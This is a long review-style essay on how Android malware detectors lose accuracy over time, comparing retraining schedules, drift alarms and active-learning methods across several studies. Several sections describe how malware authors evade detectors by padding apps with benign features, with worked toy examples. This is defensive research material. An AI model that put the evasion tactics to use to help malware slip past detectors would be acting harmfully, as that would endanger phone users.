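Hypercube follows these recommendations by using Google Play apps, upload dates, a threshold of two and 10% malware. Of the 42 Android malware datasets that Chow and colleagues surveyed, 40 broke at least three of their recommendations, so older figures for how fast detectors age are probably unreliable.

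Hypercube contains only Google Play apps, whereas Google finds many of its new malicious apps outside the store. The 10% share is a 2019 estimate that may be out of date, and random sampling can miss rare families. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a low F1 does not prove a test is realistic. The fall from 80.4 to 26.7 is good evidence that detectors get worse over time on recent Google Play apps, but the numbers may not hold for apps from other sources.

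### Natural and adversarial drift

Even a well-designed test does not show why the apps changed. Some drift would happen without any malware detectors. For example, Google replaces an interface, developers adopt a new advertising library, or criminals switch from premium-rate text fraud to stealing bank logins because it pays better.

Other drift is a response to detection. *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) examines this problem. According to Baqazi's course slides on the paper, which have the same title, adversarial drift covers both changes designed to evade a classifier immediately and changes designed to make later evasion easier. For example, an attacker might pad a trojan with a map and a cloud backup to evade the current detector. To prepare for later evasion, an attacker might plant harmless apps that send texts, so that the next version of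 the detector gives the SMS feature less weight.

Adversarial drift can be any of the three changes described above. A padded trojan may have a vector that the detector has never seen, which is covariate shift. If the trojan instead has the same vector as a popular messaging app, it changes the relation between features and labels. An analyst therefore can't tell from the type of shift whether someone was trying to evade detection.

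Suppose the string for a text-sending function disappears from new versions of a trojan. Its developers may have moved to a newer Android function, hidden the call from scanners, or stopped sending premium texts. In each case, the same position in the feature vector changes from 1 to 0.

If benign apps stop calling the same function in the same months as the trojan, a platform change is the most likely cause. If they don't, an analyst can run the trojan. If it still sends texts, that would suggest its authors hid the call, but they may have hidden it from human analysts or rival criminals rather than from a classifier. The large datasets contain only the finished apps and their labels, with no record of the versions that a scanner rejected or what the authors changed in response.

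The question is even harder to answer because researchers usually train the detectors in these studies years after the test apps came out, so the malware authors cannot have been trying to evade those particular models. At most, they were evading commercial scanners and happened to change features that Drebin also uses. Selection could have a similar effect without any change to the code. If scanners catch one family and miss another, the missed family can spread and make up more of the next year's malware. Dnotua might have grown for this reason, or its operators might have had a better way to distribute it.

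The labels probably hide some adversarial drift as well, because they come from antivirus engines. Malware that evades every engine is labeled benign, so if it also evades the detector under test, the researchers count the detector's answer as correct. The measured decline therefore leaves out the most successful evasion.

McFadden and colleagues accept that drift in malware is at least partly linked to evasion. Their detectors fell from 80.4 to 26.7 without any attack by the researchers, but real malware authors were trying to avoid detection throughout those years, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole loss to natural ageing.

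An experiment can separate drift from evasion more cleanly by modifying some of the apps and comparing a detector's results on the modified and original versions. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) does this with more than a decade of Android apps, and describes the interaction between drift and robustness as still not well understood. The comparison isolates the effect of the added attack, but it cannot show how much evasion the original malware already contained.

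## How often should a detector be retrained, and on which apps?

Retraining recovers much of the accuracy that a detector loses over time, but every round requires labels, computing time and testing, so an operator has to decide when to retrain and which apps to use. In *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023) tested both decisions on three detectors that were not designed to be updated: Drebin, MaMaDroid and DroidDet, which applies an ensemble of decision trees to permissions, intents and API calls.

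Each detector started with 2,400 apps from 2012, half of them malicious. It then classified 110 new apps a month, ten of them malicious, from 2013 to 2019. Every quarter, the researchers measured

A = (recall + share of benign apps passed) / 2

which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

### A fixed schedule or a drift alarm

A fixed retraining schedule is easy to plan, but apps don't change at a steady pace. A short-lived malware family can appear and disappear between two updates, while retraining achieves little when apps have barely changed. With a drift alarm, the operator updates the detector only when apps seem to have changed.

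Molina-Coronado and colleagues used the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up shortfalls in performance. If A(n) is the detector's performance in the nth quarter since the last alarm, the running total is

C(1) = 0

C(n) = min(0, C(n−1) + A(n) − average of A(1) to A(n−1))

and the alarm goes off when C(n) falls below −0.02. Suppose A is 0.85 for two quarters, then 0.84, then 0.83. The third quarter takes the total to −0.010. The fourth is 0.017 below the average so far, which takes the total to −0.027 and triggers retraining.

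Compared with never updating, retraining improved performance by 23% for Drebin, 16% for MaMaDroid and 15% for DroidDet. The alarm achieved most of this with far fewer updates:

| Detector | Average A, quarterly updates | Average A, updates after an alarm | Number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.88 | 0.85 | 7 instead of 28 |
| DroidDet | 0.79 | 0.76 | 8 instead of 28 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.74 | 0.72 | 7 instead of 28 |

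The alarm saves computing time, but calculating A still requires the true labels of recent apps, which the experiment assumed were known. The alarm may also have reacted to chance. Each quarter contained only 30 malicious apps, so missing one more lowers A by 0.017, almost enough to trigger an update.

Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, used an alarm that doesn't depend on the detector's mistakes. They divided each of five Android malware families into batches of 50 apps in order of date, then grouped the apps in each pair of neighbouring batches by similarity. For each app, let a be its average distance from the other apps in its group and b its average distance from the apps in the nearest other group. The silhouette coefficient is

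(b − a) / max(a, b)

and is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart. A change of more than 0.05 in the average coefficient triggered retraining. This required 256 models instead of the 423 needed to retrain at every batch, and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

However, their classifiers only distinguished between malware families, and the alarm worked on apps whose family was already known. The experiment therefore shows that an alarm can detect changes within a family, but not that it would detect a new family among thousands of benign apps.

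### All past apps or a recent window

Training on all past apps preserves old knowledge, but the training set keeps growing and old apps can outweigh new ones. Training only on a recent window of apps discards the oldest ones, including those from families that may return. Molina-Coronado and colleagues compared these options while retraining every quarter. They also tried three ways of adding only selected apps to the training set. Uncertainty sampling picks the apps the detector is least sure about, a contrastive method picks apps unlike those in the training data, and the third is a clustering method of their own.

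| Training data | New apps to label | Drebin | DroidDet | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past apps | 100% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Last 2,000 apps | 100% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Last 1,000 apps | 100% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last 100 apps | 30% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Clustering | 70% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Clustering | 15% | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Contrastive method | 15% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
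| Uncertainty sampling | 15% | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Detectors retrained on a window of 1,000 apps, about nine months' worth, did almost as well as those retrained on the full history. Those retrained on a window of 100 apps did much worse, probably because it contained only about nine malicious apps. With 15% of the labels, or about 50 apps a quarter, the contrastive method came within four points of the full history for every detector.

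The clustering method groups apps that call similar API functions. An analyst labels one representative of each unfamiliar group, and the other members receive the same label. Only the two most recent apps from each group enter the training set, which prevents a family with thousands of near-identical copies from dominating it. The shared labels were wrong for only 0.05% of apps, but a malware author who knew about the method could try to get malware placed in a benign group.

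One compromise is to retrain on new apps and a sample of old ones, which researchers call replay. *Temporal Incremental Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) also explores incremental learning as an alternative to repeatedly training on the full history, although it does so for sorting malware into families.

### One monthly round of active learning

Labelling even 15% of new apps is impractical for a large market. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of more than 300,000 new malicious Android apps a month and about 80 manual reviews a day for one analyst. Reviewing all of that malware would take 3,750 analyst-days a month, not counting benign apps. Researchers therefore usually assume that analysts can label only a small, fixed number of apps, often 400 a month, and use active learning to choose which ones.

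A typical monthly round goes as follows:

1. The current detector classifies the month's new apps and gives each one a probability p of being malware.
2. A selection rule calculates how uncertain each verdict is. The simplest formula is 1 − max(p, 1 − p), so an app with p = 0.55 scores 0.45 and one with p = 0.97 scores 0.03.
3. The rule ranks the apps and passes the 400 most uncertain ones to analysts.
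4. The analysts label each app as malicious or benign and, for some methods, name its malware family.
5. The operator adds the labelled apps to the training set and updates the detector.
6. The operator tests the new version and deploys it for the following month.

Researchers usually simulate the analysts with VirusTotal labels collected long after the apps appeared. During the experiment, these labels are available immediately and always match the labels used for testing.

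Under the simple formula, a new malware family that looks benign enough to get p = 0.02 ranks near the bottom, so no analyst ever sees it. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) designed the selection rule in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* to address this weakness. Their detector, HCC, uses malware family names as extra guidance.

### How Chen, Ding and Wagner choose apps

HCC has an encoder, a neural network that turns each app into a point in space, and a classifier that labels the point. Training penalises pairs of apps according to the distance d between their points, where m is a fixed margin:

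| Pair of apps | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Two malicious apps from the same family | d |
| Two benign apps, or malicious apps from different families | max(0, d − m) |
| One malicious and one benign app | max(0, 2m − d) |

Members of a family therefore end up close together, all malware ends up in the same region, and benign apps end up at least 2m away if training succeeds. The rule for different families is new. An earlier method, CADE, treats two malware families as no more alike than malware and benign software. In an example by Chen and colleagues, this kind of training put half of the apps from an unknown family in or near the benign region.

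To find uncertain apps, they place each new app among its nearest neighbours in the training set, pretend that the detector's own verdict is correct, and calculate the penalties. Take m = 1 and an app that the detector calls benign. If its neighbours are a benign app at a distance of 0.6 and a malicious one at 0.5, the penalties are

max(0, 0.6 − 1) + max(0, 2 − 0.5) = 0 + 1.5 = 1.5

The high value means the verdict conflicts with a known malicious neighbour. If the detector calls a new FakeInstaller variant malware and the variant has only malicious neighbours at a distance of 0.3, the variant scores 0, so analysts don't need to see it. The full score also includes the classifier's ordinary uncertainty.

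Chen and colleagues tested this on APIGraph, a dataset of apps from 2012 to 2018, and on AndroZoo apps from 2019 to 2021. They updated the detector every month and compared it with a linear SVM that used the simple uncertainty formula, usually the strongest of the earlier methods. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Labels a month | APIGraph, SVM | APIGraph, HCC | AndroZoo, SVM | AndroZoo, HCC |
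|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.7 | 89.2 | 63.4 | 79.9 |
| 100 | 88.4 | 90.4 | 68.3 | 80.1 |
| 200 | 88.5 | 92.7 | 70.2 | 80.5 |
| 400 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 74.1 | 85.8 |

On APIGraph, a classifier without updates missed an average of 38% of malware. With 200 labels a month, the SVM missed 14% and HCC missed 9%, with fewer false alarms. Chen and colleagues also calculate that HCC needs an eighth as many labels as earlier methods, reaching an F1 of 89 with 50 a month instead of 400. But the SVM was already within 1.3 points of that F1 with 50 labels, so HCC's advantage is smaller than this comparison suggests.

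The paper's best evidence for HCC's selection rule is Mecor, a ransomware family. In June 2014, both detectors missed every Mecor app, and F1 fell to 0.83 for HCC and 0.79 for the SVM. HCC's rule selected some of these apps for labelling that month, and its F1 rose to 0.94 in July. The SVM's rule selected none, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year.

However, the selection rule accounts for only part of HCC's lead. With 200 labels a month on APIGraph, the new detector with the simple uncertainty formula reached 91.5, three points above the SVM. The new selection rule added another 1.2 points.

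These tests make monthly updating look easier than it is. In the AndroZoo data for 2021, 400 labels cover about 31% of the month's apps, a larger share than any large store could label. The malware came from apps that many antivirus engines had flagged, which are probably easier to detect. In Herzog and colleagues' harder test, where flags from two engines were enough to count an app as malware, detectors scored far lower with the same 400 labels a month.

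### Training from scratch or continuing from the old model

Once the new labels arrive, the operator can train a new model from scratch (a cold start) or continue training the old one (a warm start, also called fine-tuning). Chen and colleagues recommend a warm start for neural networks. Their initial training set contained about 30,000 apps, far more than a month's new labels, and a model trained from scratch has to learn the old and new apps together. A warm-started model already fits the old apps, so its largest errors are on the new ones, and training concentrates on those.

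Their results support this advice only in part. They compared both options on two datasets with four labelling budgets. The warm start did better in six of the eight cases for a neural network with simple uncertainty sampling, and in five for an improved version of CADE. With 400 labels a month on AndroZoo, a warm start reduced that version's F1 from 77.9 to 68.0. An operator should therefore test both options on recent data.

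### Getting by with fewer labels

Later methods also train on apps that analysts never label. CITADEL begins with labels for 40% of its initial training apps. For an unlabelled app, it randomly flips 1% of the features and runs the detector on the result. If the detector is at least 95% confident in its verdict, CITADEL treats that verdict as the label. It then flips 5% of the features and trains the detector to give the same label. The detector thus learns not to depend on a few features that might disappear from the next version of the malware.

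To choose apps for analysts, CITADEL adds up three measures: how close the two class probabilities are, how low the detector's confidence is, and how far the app is from the nearest labelled one. With only two classes, the first two are the same measure, because the gap between the probabilities is 2p − 1, where p is the higher probability. CITADEL therefore counts confidence twice and distance once.

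Haque and colleagues report that CITADEL beat HCC on four datasets at every budget from 50 to 400 labels a month, and that its training was up to 24 times faster than that of earlier methods. On AndroZoo, its lead depends on their own rerun of HCC, which scored about ten points lower than Chen and colleagues had reported for the same data:

| Dataset and monthly labels | HCC, original result | HCC, rerun | CITADEL |
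|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph, 50 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| APIGraph, 400 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 93.5 |
| AndroZoo, 50 | 79.9 | 69.5 | 72.7 |
| AndroZoo, 400 | 85.8 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| LAMDA, 50 | – | 37.4 | 70.9 |
| LAMDA, 400 | – | 43.0 | 77.7 |

HCC is still ahead on AndroZoo, according to the original results. CITADEL's large lead on LAMDA, which covers apps from 2013 to 2025, needs caution because HCC flagged about 90% of benign apps as malware in that test. Any operator would notice such a failure before deployment. LAMDA's malware share is also unrealistic, falling from 51% of apps in 2013 to less than 0.1% in 2025.

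*SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) starts with labels for only 20% of the apps in the initial months. It matches each unlabelled app with a similar labelled one and trains the detector to represent the two alike. In later months, it sends analysts the apps that differ most from what the detector has learned. The researchers measured AUT using the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the results at all thresholds. For malware in the later AndroZoo months, SEED scored 0.855 with 20% of the labels, compared with 0.780 for HCC with 20% and 0.879 for HCC with full labels.

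SEED thus recovers most of the performance that HCC loses when labels are scarce. But A-GEM, an older general-purpose method that uses stored examples to correct the direction of each training step, scored 0.938 with full labels, so more labels may still help more than a better method.

The learning method can also affect detection performance when the labeling budget stays the same. In Herzog and colleagues' test, with 400 labels a month, DRMD's F1 was about six points higher than DeepDrebin's.

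### How long a new family goes unlearned

The benefit of frequent updates depends on how quickly labels arrive. Suppose that an operator updates the detector every T days and that a reliable label takes D days. A new family appears at a random point in the cycle. After D days its label is ready, and the wait for the next update is then anywhere from 0 to T days, or T/2 on average:

average exposure = D + T/2

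With monthly updates and a ten-day label delay, this gives 10 + 15 = 25 days. Daily updates reduce it only to 10.5 days.

| Update interval | Labels take 2 days | Labels take 10 days | Labels take 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 47 | 55 | 75 |
| 30 days | 17 | 25 | 45 |
| 7 days | 5.5 | 13.5 | 33.5 |
| 1 day | 2.5 | 10.5 | 30.5 |

Updating a detector weekly instead of monthly shortens the average wait for the next update by 11.5 days, and updating daily shortens it by only three more. If labels take 30 days to arrive, halving that delay helps slightly more than replacing monthly updates with daily ones.

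The formula assumes that the old detector misses the family completely, that one update is enough to learn it, and that training, testing and distribution take no time. It also assumes that analysts receive an example of the family as soon as it appears. In the monthly round described above, though, selection happens only at the end of the month, so a new family waits 15 days for it on average. If its labels miss that update and wait for the next one, the total wait is 15 + 30 = 45 days.

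The selection rule may also miss the family. If each monthly round has a 50% chance of selecting one of the family's apps, the first selection takes two rounds on average, which adds another 30 days. Daily updates with the same rule would not have helped the SVM that never selected a Mecor app in 2014 learn that family sooner.

The right value for D depends on what counts as a reliable label. An analyst can classify an app on the day it arrives, but Haque and colleagues note that antivirus companies may take weeks to agree on a new variant. According to Amalapuram and colleagues, VirusTotal labels can take weeks to several months to settle, so they tested versions of SEED that wait one, three or eleven months before adding new apps to the store of examples it replays. If an operator waited three months before training on new apps at all, a detector updated monthly would take about 105 days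 to learn a new family.

### Declining to decide between updates

An operator can reduce the harm from an outdated detector by letting it abstain when an app looks unfamiliar. Transcend and its successor Transcendent (also the name of the dataset discussed earlier) do this by comparing each new app with a set of known ones.

As Chen and colleagues describe it, Transcendent first measures how much a new app differs from the training data. It then calculates the app's credibility, which is the share of known apps with the predicted label that are even more unusual. If the detector labels an app malware and only three of 100 known malicious apps are more unusual, the credibility is 3%, so the app hardly resembles known malware. Transcendent also tests the opposite label. If 20 of 100 known benign apps are more unusual than the new one, its credibility as a benign app is 20%, and the confidence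 in the malware verdict is 100% − 20% = 80%. Low credibility or low confidence is a reason to abstain.

Abstention avoids some wrong verdicts, but somebody still has to decide what happens to the app. A store can delay publication until an analyst has examined the app, whereas a phone has to allow or block the installation. A detector that abstains on 5% of 10,000 new apps leaves 500 to review, which exceeds a budget of 400 labels. The queue grows as the detector ages, because more new apps differ from its training data.

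Analysts can also use credibility to choose which apps to label. With 200 labels a month on APIGraph, Chen and colleagues got an F1 of 88.2 from an SVM by labelling the apps with the lowest credibility, and 88.5 by using simple uncertainty sampling. When they measured credibility in HCC's space of encoded apps, F1 rose to 90.2. How well credibility works for this evidently depends on how the detector represents apps.

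All of these methods require the detector's confidence to fall when its verdict is likely to be wrong. This can fail under drift. In Mecor, the SVM always misclassified one family, but its uncertainty score never led analysts to that family. A change to the detector can also make its confidence scores less reliable, as the non-negative final layer of MalSets did. An operator who keeps the same abstention threshold after an update may therefore send analysts too many apps or too few. To check the threshold after each update, the operator needs some randomly chosen apps with labels, because active learning selects unusually difficult apps.

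### What faster updates cost

At 80 reviews a day, one analyst needs five days to produce 400 labels. Producing 400 new labels every week takes about 20 analyst-days a month. An operator can keep the work to five days a month by spreading 400 labels across four weekly updates, but each update then has only 100 new examples.

If the detector labeled apps itself, analysts would not have to. DroidEvolver retrained on its own labels, but Chen and colleagues cite later research showing that its wrong labels soon corrupted its training. CITADEL reduces this risk by using only the labels it is confident in and still consulting analysts, though confident labels can also be wrong.

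A linear SVM takes little computation to retrain, whereas HCC and CADE need another round of neural-network training before each selection of apps. Every new version also needs testing, partly because an updated model can miss malware that the old one caught. More frequent updates leave less time for this testing and for labels to stabilize, and they give attackers more opportunities to influence the training data.

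The experiments offer little guidance on the best interval. Molina-Coronado and colleagues compared updating every quarter, updating when an alarm went off, and never updating. Mishra and Stamp made a similar comparison, but their scheduled updates came after every 50 apps from a family, which could span a few days or many months. Chen and colleagues and Haque and colleagues updated their detectors every month and varied the number of labels. None of them compared weekly, monthly and quarterly updates on the same apps. A fair comparison would keep the total number of labels equal, for example 1,200 a quarter, 400 a month or about 92 a week, and delay every label by a realistic amount of time.

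## Does retraining keep a detector robust to evasion?

Operators retrain a detector to keep it accurate on new apps. Researchers usually compare update schedules on apps that nobody modified for the test, so the resulting F1 scores provide little evidence about evasion. Each update changes the detector's weights, which might cause an attack prepared against the previous version to fail. But an update can also overwrite the weights that made a hardened detector robust.

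### Does age make evasion easier?

If a detector gets easier to evade as it ages, retraining should help simply by making it newer. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* examines this with KronoDroid, a dataset of apps from 2008 to 2020. One part contains about 78,000 apps run on a real phone, and the other contains about 64,000 run on an emulator. Each app has 166 static features (permissions and intents) and 288 dynamic features (counts of the app's system calls, or requests to the operating system).

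The researchers sorted the apps by year and trained seven detectors: a random forest, boosted trees, four neural networks, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an app according to the most similar training apps. They compared three ways of training:

- **Same-year:** the training and test apps come from one year.
- **Cross-year:** the detector trains on one year and classifies apps from other years without an update.
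- **Expanding-window:** the detector trains on all apps up to a certain year and classifies later ones.

For the main attack, the researchers trained a simple linear surrogate on data from the same period as the detector's. They then changed the features that most increased the surrogate's error, on average four or five permissions or intents per app, and tested the seven detectors on the modified vectors. This was a feature-space attack, so they built no modified apps, and the attack could delete a permission that the malware needs.

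Adversarial accuracy is the share of modified test apps that a detector still labels correctly. In the cross-year tests, it fell further below its same-year value as the gap between training and test years grew. The rank correlation between the gap and the drop in accuracy was 0.56 to 0.76, where 1 would mean that a larger gap always went with a larger drop.

However, adversarial accuracy also falls when a detector makes more mistakes on unmodified apps. On the emulator's dynamic features, this accounts for almost the whole loss. Cross-year accuracy was 74.3% without an attack and 72.8% with one, and the attack overturned only 0.3% of correct verdicts. Yet adversarial accuracy was 18 points below its same-year value. The detectors had aged, but the attack contributed very little. (It could change each system-call count by at most one, so the result doesn't prove that dynamic features resist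 evasion.)

The attack did much more damage on static features, where it lowered cross-year accuracy from 80.7% to 49.8% on the emulator and from 86.1% to 59.6% on the phone. But its success rate was usually no higher on other years than on the training year, and the median ratio between the two rates was 1.02 on the emulator and 1.00 on the phone. The success rate did rise for some detectors trained on the earliest years. A second attack had no effect, but the researchers rightly don't count that as robustness, because rounding the attack's changes to valid feature values removed nearly all of them.

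McFadden and colleagues provide clearer evidence that detectors become easier to evade as they age. They ran their attacks on malware from the detectors' training year and from each of the next three years, without updating the detectors. The table gives the attack success rates and the share of malware that the detectors missed before any attack.

| Age of detector | Missed before attack | REPLICANT | APG | Random choice |
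|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training year | 35.6% | 70.0% | 53.4% | 46.2% |
| 1 year | 63.8% | 78.7% | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| 2 years | 86.6% | 89.4% | 82.8% | 77.1% |
| 3 years | 95.0% | 95.4% | 91.9% | 87.6% |

Of these three attacks, adding benign code at random improved most as the detector aged. Its success rate rose 41 points over the three years, while REPLICANT's rose 25. Random addition worked more often against a three-year-old detector than REPLICANT did against a new one.

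The toy detector suggests why. A trojan that sends texts, reads contacts and reports to an unknown server scores 4.5, and its author needs three benign additions to get it below the threshold of 2.0. Suppose that a later version reads the contacts through a newer function that the detector doesn't know. It scores only 3.5, so two additions are enough:

3.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.5

Drift may have removed some of the evidence that an app is malicious before the attack begins. The KronoDroid researchers propose a similar explanation, that newer apps lie closer to the boundary between malware and benign apps. Neither group measured how far apps lie from this boundary, so both explanations are plausible guesses.

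The success rates cover only malware that all seven detectors caught. By the third year this group was tiny and presumably contained the most recognisable malware, which makes the high rates more striking. The other success rates average two training years, but the last row comes only from detectors trained on 2021 apps because the dataset ends in 2024. The last increase may therefore partly reflect the choice of training year.

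For a detector that is three years old, evasion is a minor problem compared with ordinary ageing. Out of 1,000 malicious apps from 2024, a detector trained on 2021 apps caught about 50 before any attack. If REPLICANT's success rate held for all 50, the detector would still catch about two. An operator has to retrain such a detector because it misses about 950 of the apps even without an attack.

### What ordinary retraining achieves

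The KronoDroid experiment compares a detector trained on one year's data with detectors that also learn from other years' data. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts that the attack overturned. This share includes verdicts on benign apps as well as malware, so it is a broader measure than the attack success rate (ASR) in McFadden and colleagues' tests.

| Features | Training apps | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Verdicts overturned |
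|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% |
| | All years so far | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% |
| | Last three years | 80.7% | 50.8% | 29.8% |
| Static, phone | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% |
| | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| | Last three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 27.8% |
| Dynamic, emulator | One year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% |
| | All years so far | 60.5% | 57.2% | 3.1% |
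| | Last three years | 63.4% | 60.4% | 2.9% |
| Dynamic, phone | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% |
| | All years so far | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% |
| | Last three years | 68.8% | 67.5% | 1.5% |

According to *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, expanding-window training reduces the loss of robustness without eliminating it. The table supports this only for accuracy under attack on static features. Even with those features, the attack reversed a larger share of correct classifications after retraining. With dynamic features, the retrained detectors did worse in every column.

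The fall in accuracy on dynamic features is odd, since these detectors had much more training data. The researchers suggest that old apps can make it harder for detectors to adapt to new ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on only the last three years of data also lowered accuracy.

They also checked whether static features benefited only from a larger training set, by sampling apps from all years so far but keeping the training set small. On the phone, accuracy under attack was 64.2% with about 3,700 of these apps and 61.5% with the full history of about 25,000. A wider range of years can evidently help without a larger training set.

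Small differences in this table deserve little weight because the published averages don't fit together. If a detector gets 80.7% of apps right and the attack overturns 22.2% of those verdicts, at least

0.807 × (1 − 0.222) = 0.628

or 62.8% should still be right, but the table gives 49.8%. The figures summarise many pairs of years and seven detectors, and the method of averaging may explain the gap.

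McFadden and colleagues tested retraining more directly, by following seven detectors through monthly updates on apps from 2022 to 2024. They tried five procedures:

1. No update.
2. Active learning, with labels for 400 apps a month.
3. Adversarial training at the start, then no update.
4. Adversarial training at the start, then ordinary active learning.
5. Robust active learning, which adds modified malware to every update.

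For the fifth procedure, they trained a new REPLICANT policy each month to modify the malware collected that month. They labelled the modified apps that evaded the detector as malware and added them to the update. This takes computing time but no extra work from analysts, because the operator already knows the original apps are malicious.

Two versions of REPLICANT then attacked every monthly version of each detector. One had trained with full access to a detector, including its scores. The other had trained on a surrogate and received only verdicts. The table reports AUT, which averages over the whole period.

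| Procedure | F1 | ASR, full access | ASR, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, no update | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary active learning almost doubled F1 but barely hindered the attacks. Monthly updates should have reduced evasion far more if an outdated detector were the main cause. A freshly updated detector still learns to treat certain benign features as evidence that an app is not malware, so an attacker can exploit those features.

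An attacker also evidently does not need a new surrogate every time the operator retrains. McFadden and colleagues tested policies trained on a surrogate with the same detector type and features as the target, but from a different year. These policies evaded the target for 96.6% of malware, the same rate as with a surrogate from the target's own year. The surrogate and target were only one year apart, so a longer gap might matter.

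### How clean updates undo hardening

Adversarial training without updates stopped nearly all the attacks, but F1 remained low at 29.5. Adding ordinary active learning raised F1 to 47.9 but also allowed roughly a fifth of the adversarially modified malware to evade detection again. The updates used correctly labeled data from current apps, none of it poisoned.

The toy detector shows how this can happen. Suppose adversarial training has moved the weights of the map, in-app purchase and cloud backup features from −1.0 to zero. A trojan that sends texts and contacts an unknown server then scores 3.5, no matter how many of these features its author adds.

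An honest messaging app arrives the following month. It sends texts, reads contacts and has all three of the harmless features. The hardened detector gives it a score of 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 and wrongly flags it. An analyst labels it benign, and the update corrects the mistake by giving each of the three features a weight of −0.6:

2.0 + 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.2

The detector now passes the messaging app, as it should. But the padded trojan scores

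2.0 + 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.7

and passes too. A trojan that also reads contacts would score 2.7 and stay caught. The update has undone part of the hardening, which is roughly what McFadden and colleagues found.

None of the new training apps would have prevented this. A correctly labelled padded trojan would have penalised the change, but ordinary active learning adds only the apps that analysts happen to label. The detector may also learn from older modified apps if the operator keeps them in the training set. But their influence shrinks as clean apps accumulate, and a detector trained on 2021 apps receives 14,400 new labels over 36 monthly updates. Bostani and colleagues found that the proportion of modified apps helps determine how robust a detector becomes.

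The 19.4% average may understate how easy the detector was to evade in the later months. If the attack success rate rose steadily from almost zero, it would have reached nearly 40% by the end. An operator who hardens a detector once and then tests only its F1 would not notice the problem, because the updates that make the detector easier to evade also raise its F1.

Robust active learning largely avoids this. Its F1 was 0.8 points lower than that of ordinary active learning, and it kept the success rate below 1%. In the toy example, the operator would add the padded trojan to the same update as the messaging app. Training would then have to use other evidence to tell the two apart, for example by raising the weight for contacting an unknown server from 1.5 to 2.5. With the weights of the three harmless features at −0.6, the messaging app would still score 1.2, and the padded trojan would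 score 2.7.

This works only because the toy trojan and the messaging app differ in at least one feature.

### The attacks did not keep up with the detectors

The success rate of 0.6% was measured only for an attacker that never learned from the updated detector. McFadden and colleagues trained the attack policies once, in the detectors' original training period, and reused them in every later month, while the defender learned from a new attack at each update.

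A fixed policy can still add more code after a rejection, so the test is harder than sending the same finished app each month. But if the policy has learned which additions usually work, it will keep choosing them after the detector has learned to discount them, while a new policy might find others that work.

In the table above, McFadden and colleagues' fixed policies evaded hardened detectors for 0.1% of malware. When the researchers trained new policies against detectors hardened in the same way, the rate was 9.9%. The test periods differ, so the comparison is not exact, but most of the gap probably comes from the new training. One sign of this is that, against hardened detectors, the fixed policies did slightly worse with full access than with verdicts alone, so knowledge of an earlier version of the detector had apparently stopped helping.

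The success rate of an attacker who retrains after each update against robust active learning is therefore unknown. It could be close to 10%, or lower because the detector is repeatedly exposed to new attacks. Operators who use this procedure could measure the rate with little extra work. They already train a new attack policy every month to produce the modified malware, so they could run that policy on separate malware before and after updating the detector and record how often it succeeds.

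The attacker and defender in the three-year experiment also used the same stock of gadgets. In a separate test by McFadden and colleagues, gadgets the defender had never used raised the attack success rate against hardened detectors to 91.3%. The three-year experiment did not test whether monthly hardening with newly collected gadgets would prevent this increase.

The low success rates show that repeated hardening can preserve resistance to a known attack as apps change, which ordinary updates failed to do. This is useful, but it is a much weaker result than lasting robustness against an attacker who studies each new version.

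### Attacks on each month's detector

Herzog and colleagues come closer to simulating an attacker who keeps up with detector updates. In their 30-month test of MalSets and competing detectors, they attacked every monthly version of each one. The modified apps never entered the training data, so any robustness had to come from the detector itself and its ordinary updates.

APG chose its gadgets to suit the current detector, whereas the random attacks had nothing to renew. The table gives the mean success rate over time. (EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero could see confidence scores in this test.)

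| Attack | What the attacker knew | Ordinary detectors | Monotone detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from all gadgets | verdicts only | 62.3% | 0% |
| Random, from useful gadgets | verdicts and features | 82.8% | 0% |
| AdvDroidZero | verdicts, features and scores | 61.3% | 0% |
| EvadeDroid | verdicts, features and scores | 89.5% | 0% |
| APG | the whole detector | 96.4% | 0% |

Monthly updates thus gave ordinary detectors little protection, even against an attacker who knew nothing about their features and added code at random. The rates probably overstate what attackers would achieve with working apps, because the limit of 100 gadgets per app is generous and the researchers calculated the changes to each feature vector without building the apps.

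APG evaded RAMDA, which was designed to resist evasion, 64.4% of the time, and every other non-monotone detector from earlier work at least 95.7% of the time. RAMDA's lower rate may reflect a weakness of APG more than a strength of the detector. In McFadden and colleagues' test with matched surrogates, APG evaded RAMDA for 64.5% of malware, but REPLICANT evaded it for 99.9%. An operator who had tested RAMDA only with APG would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

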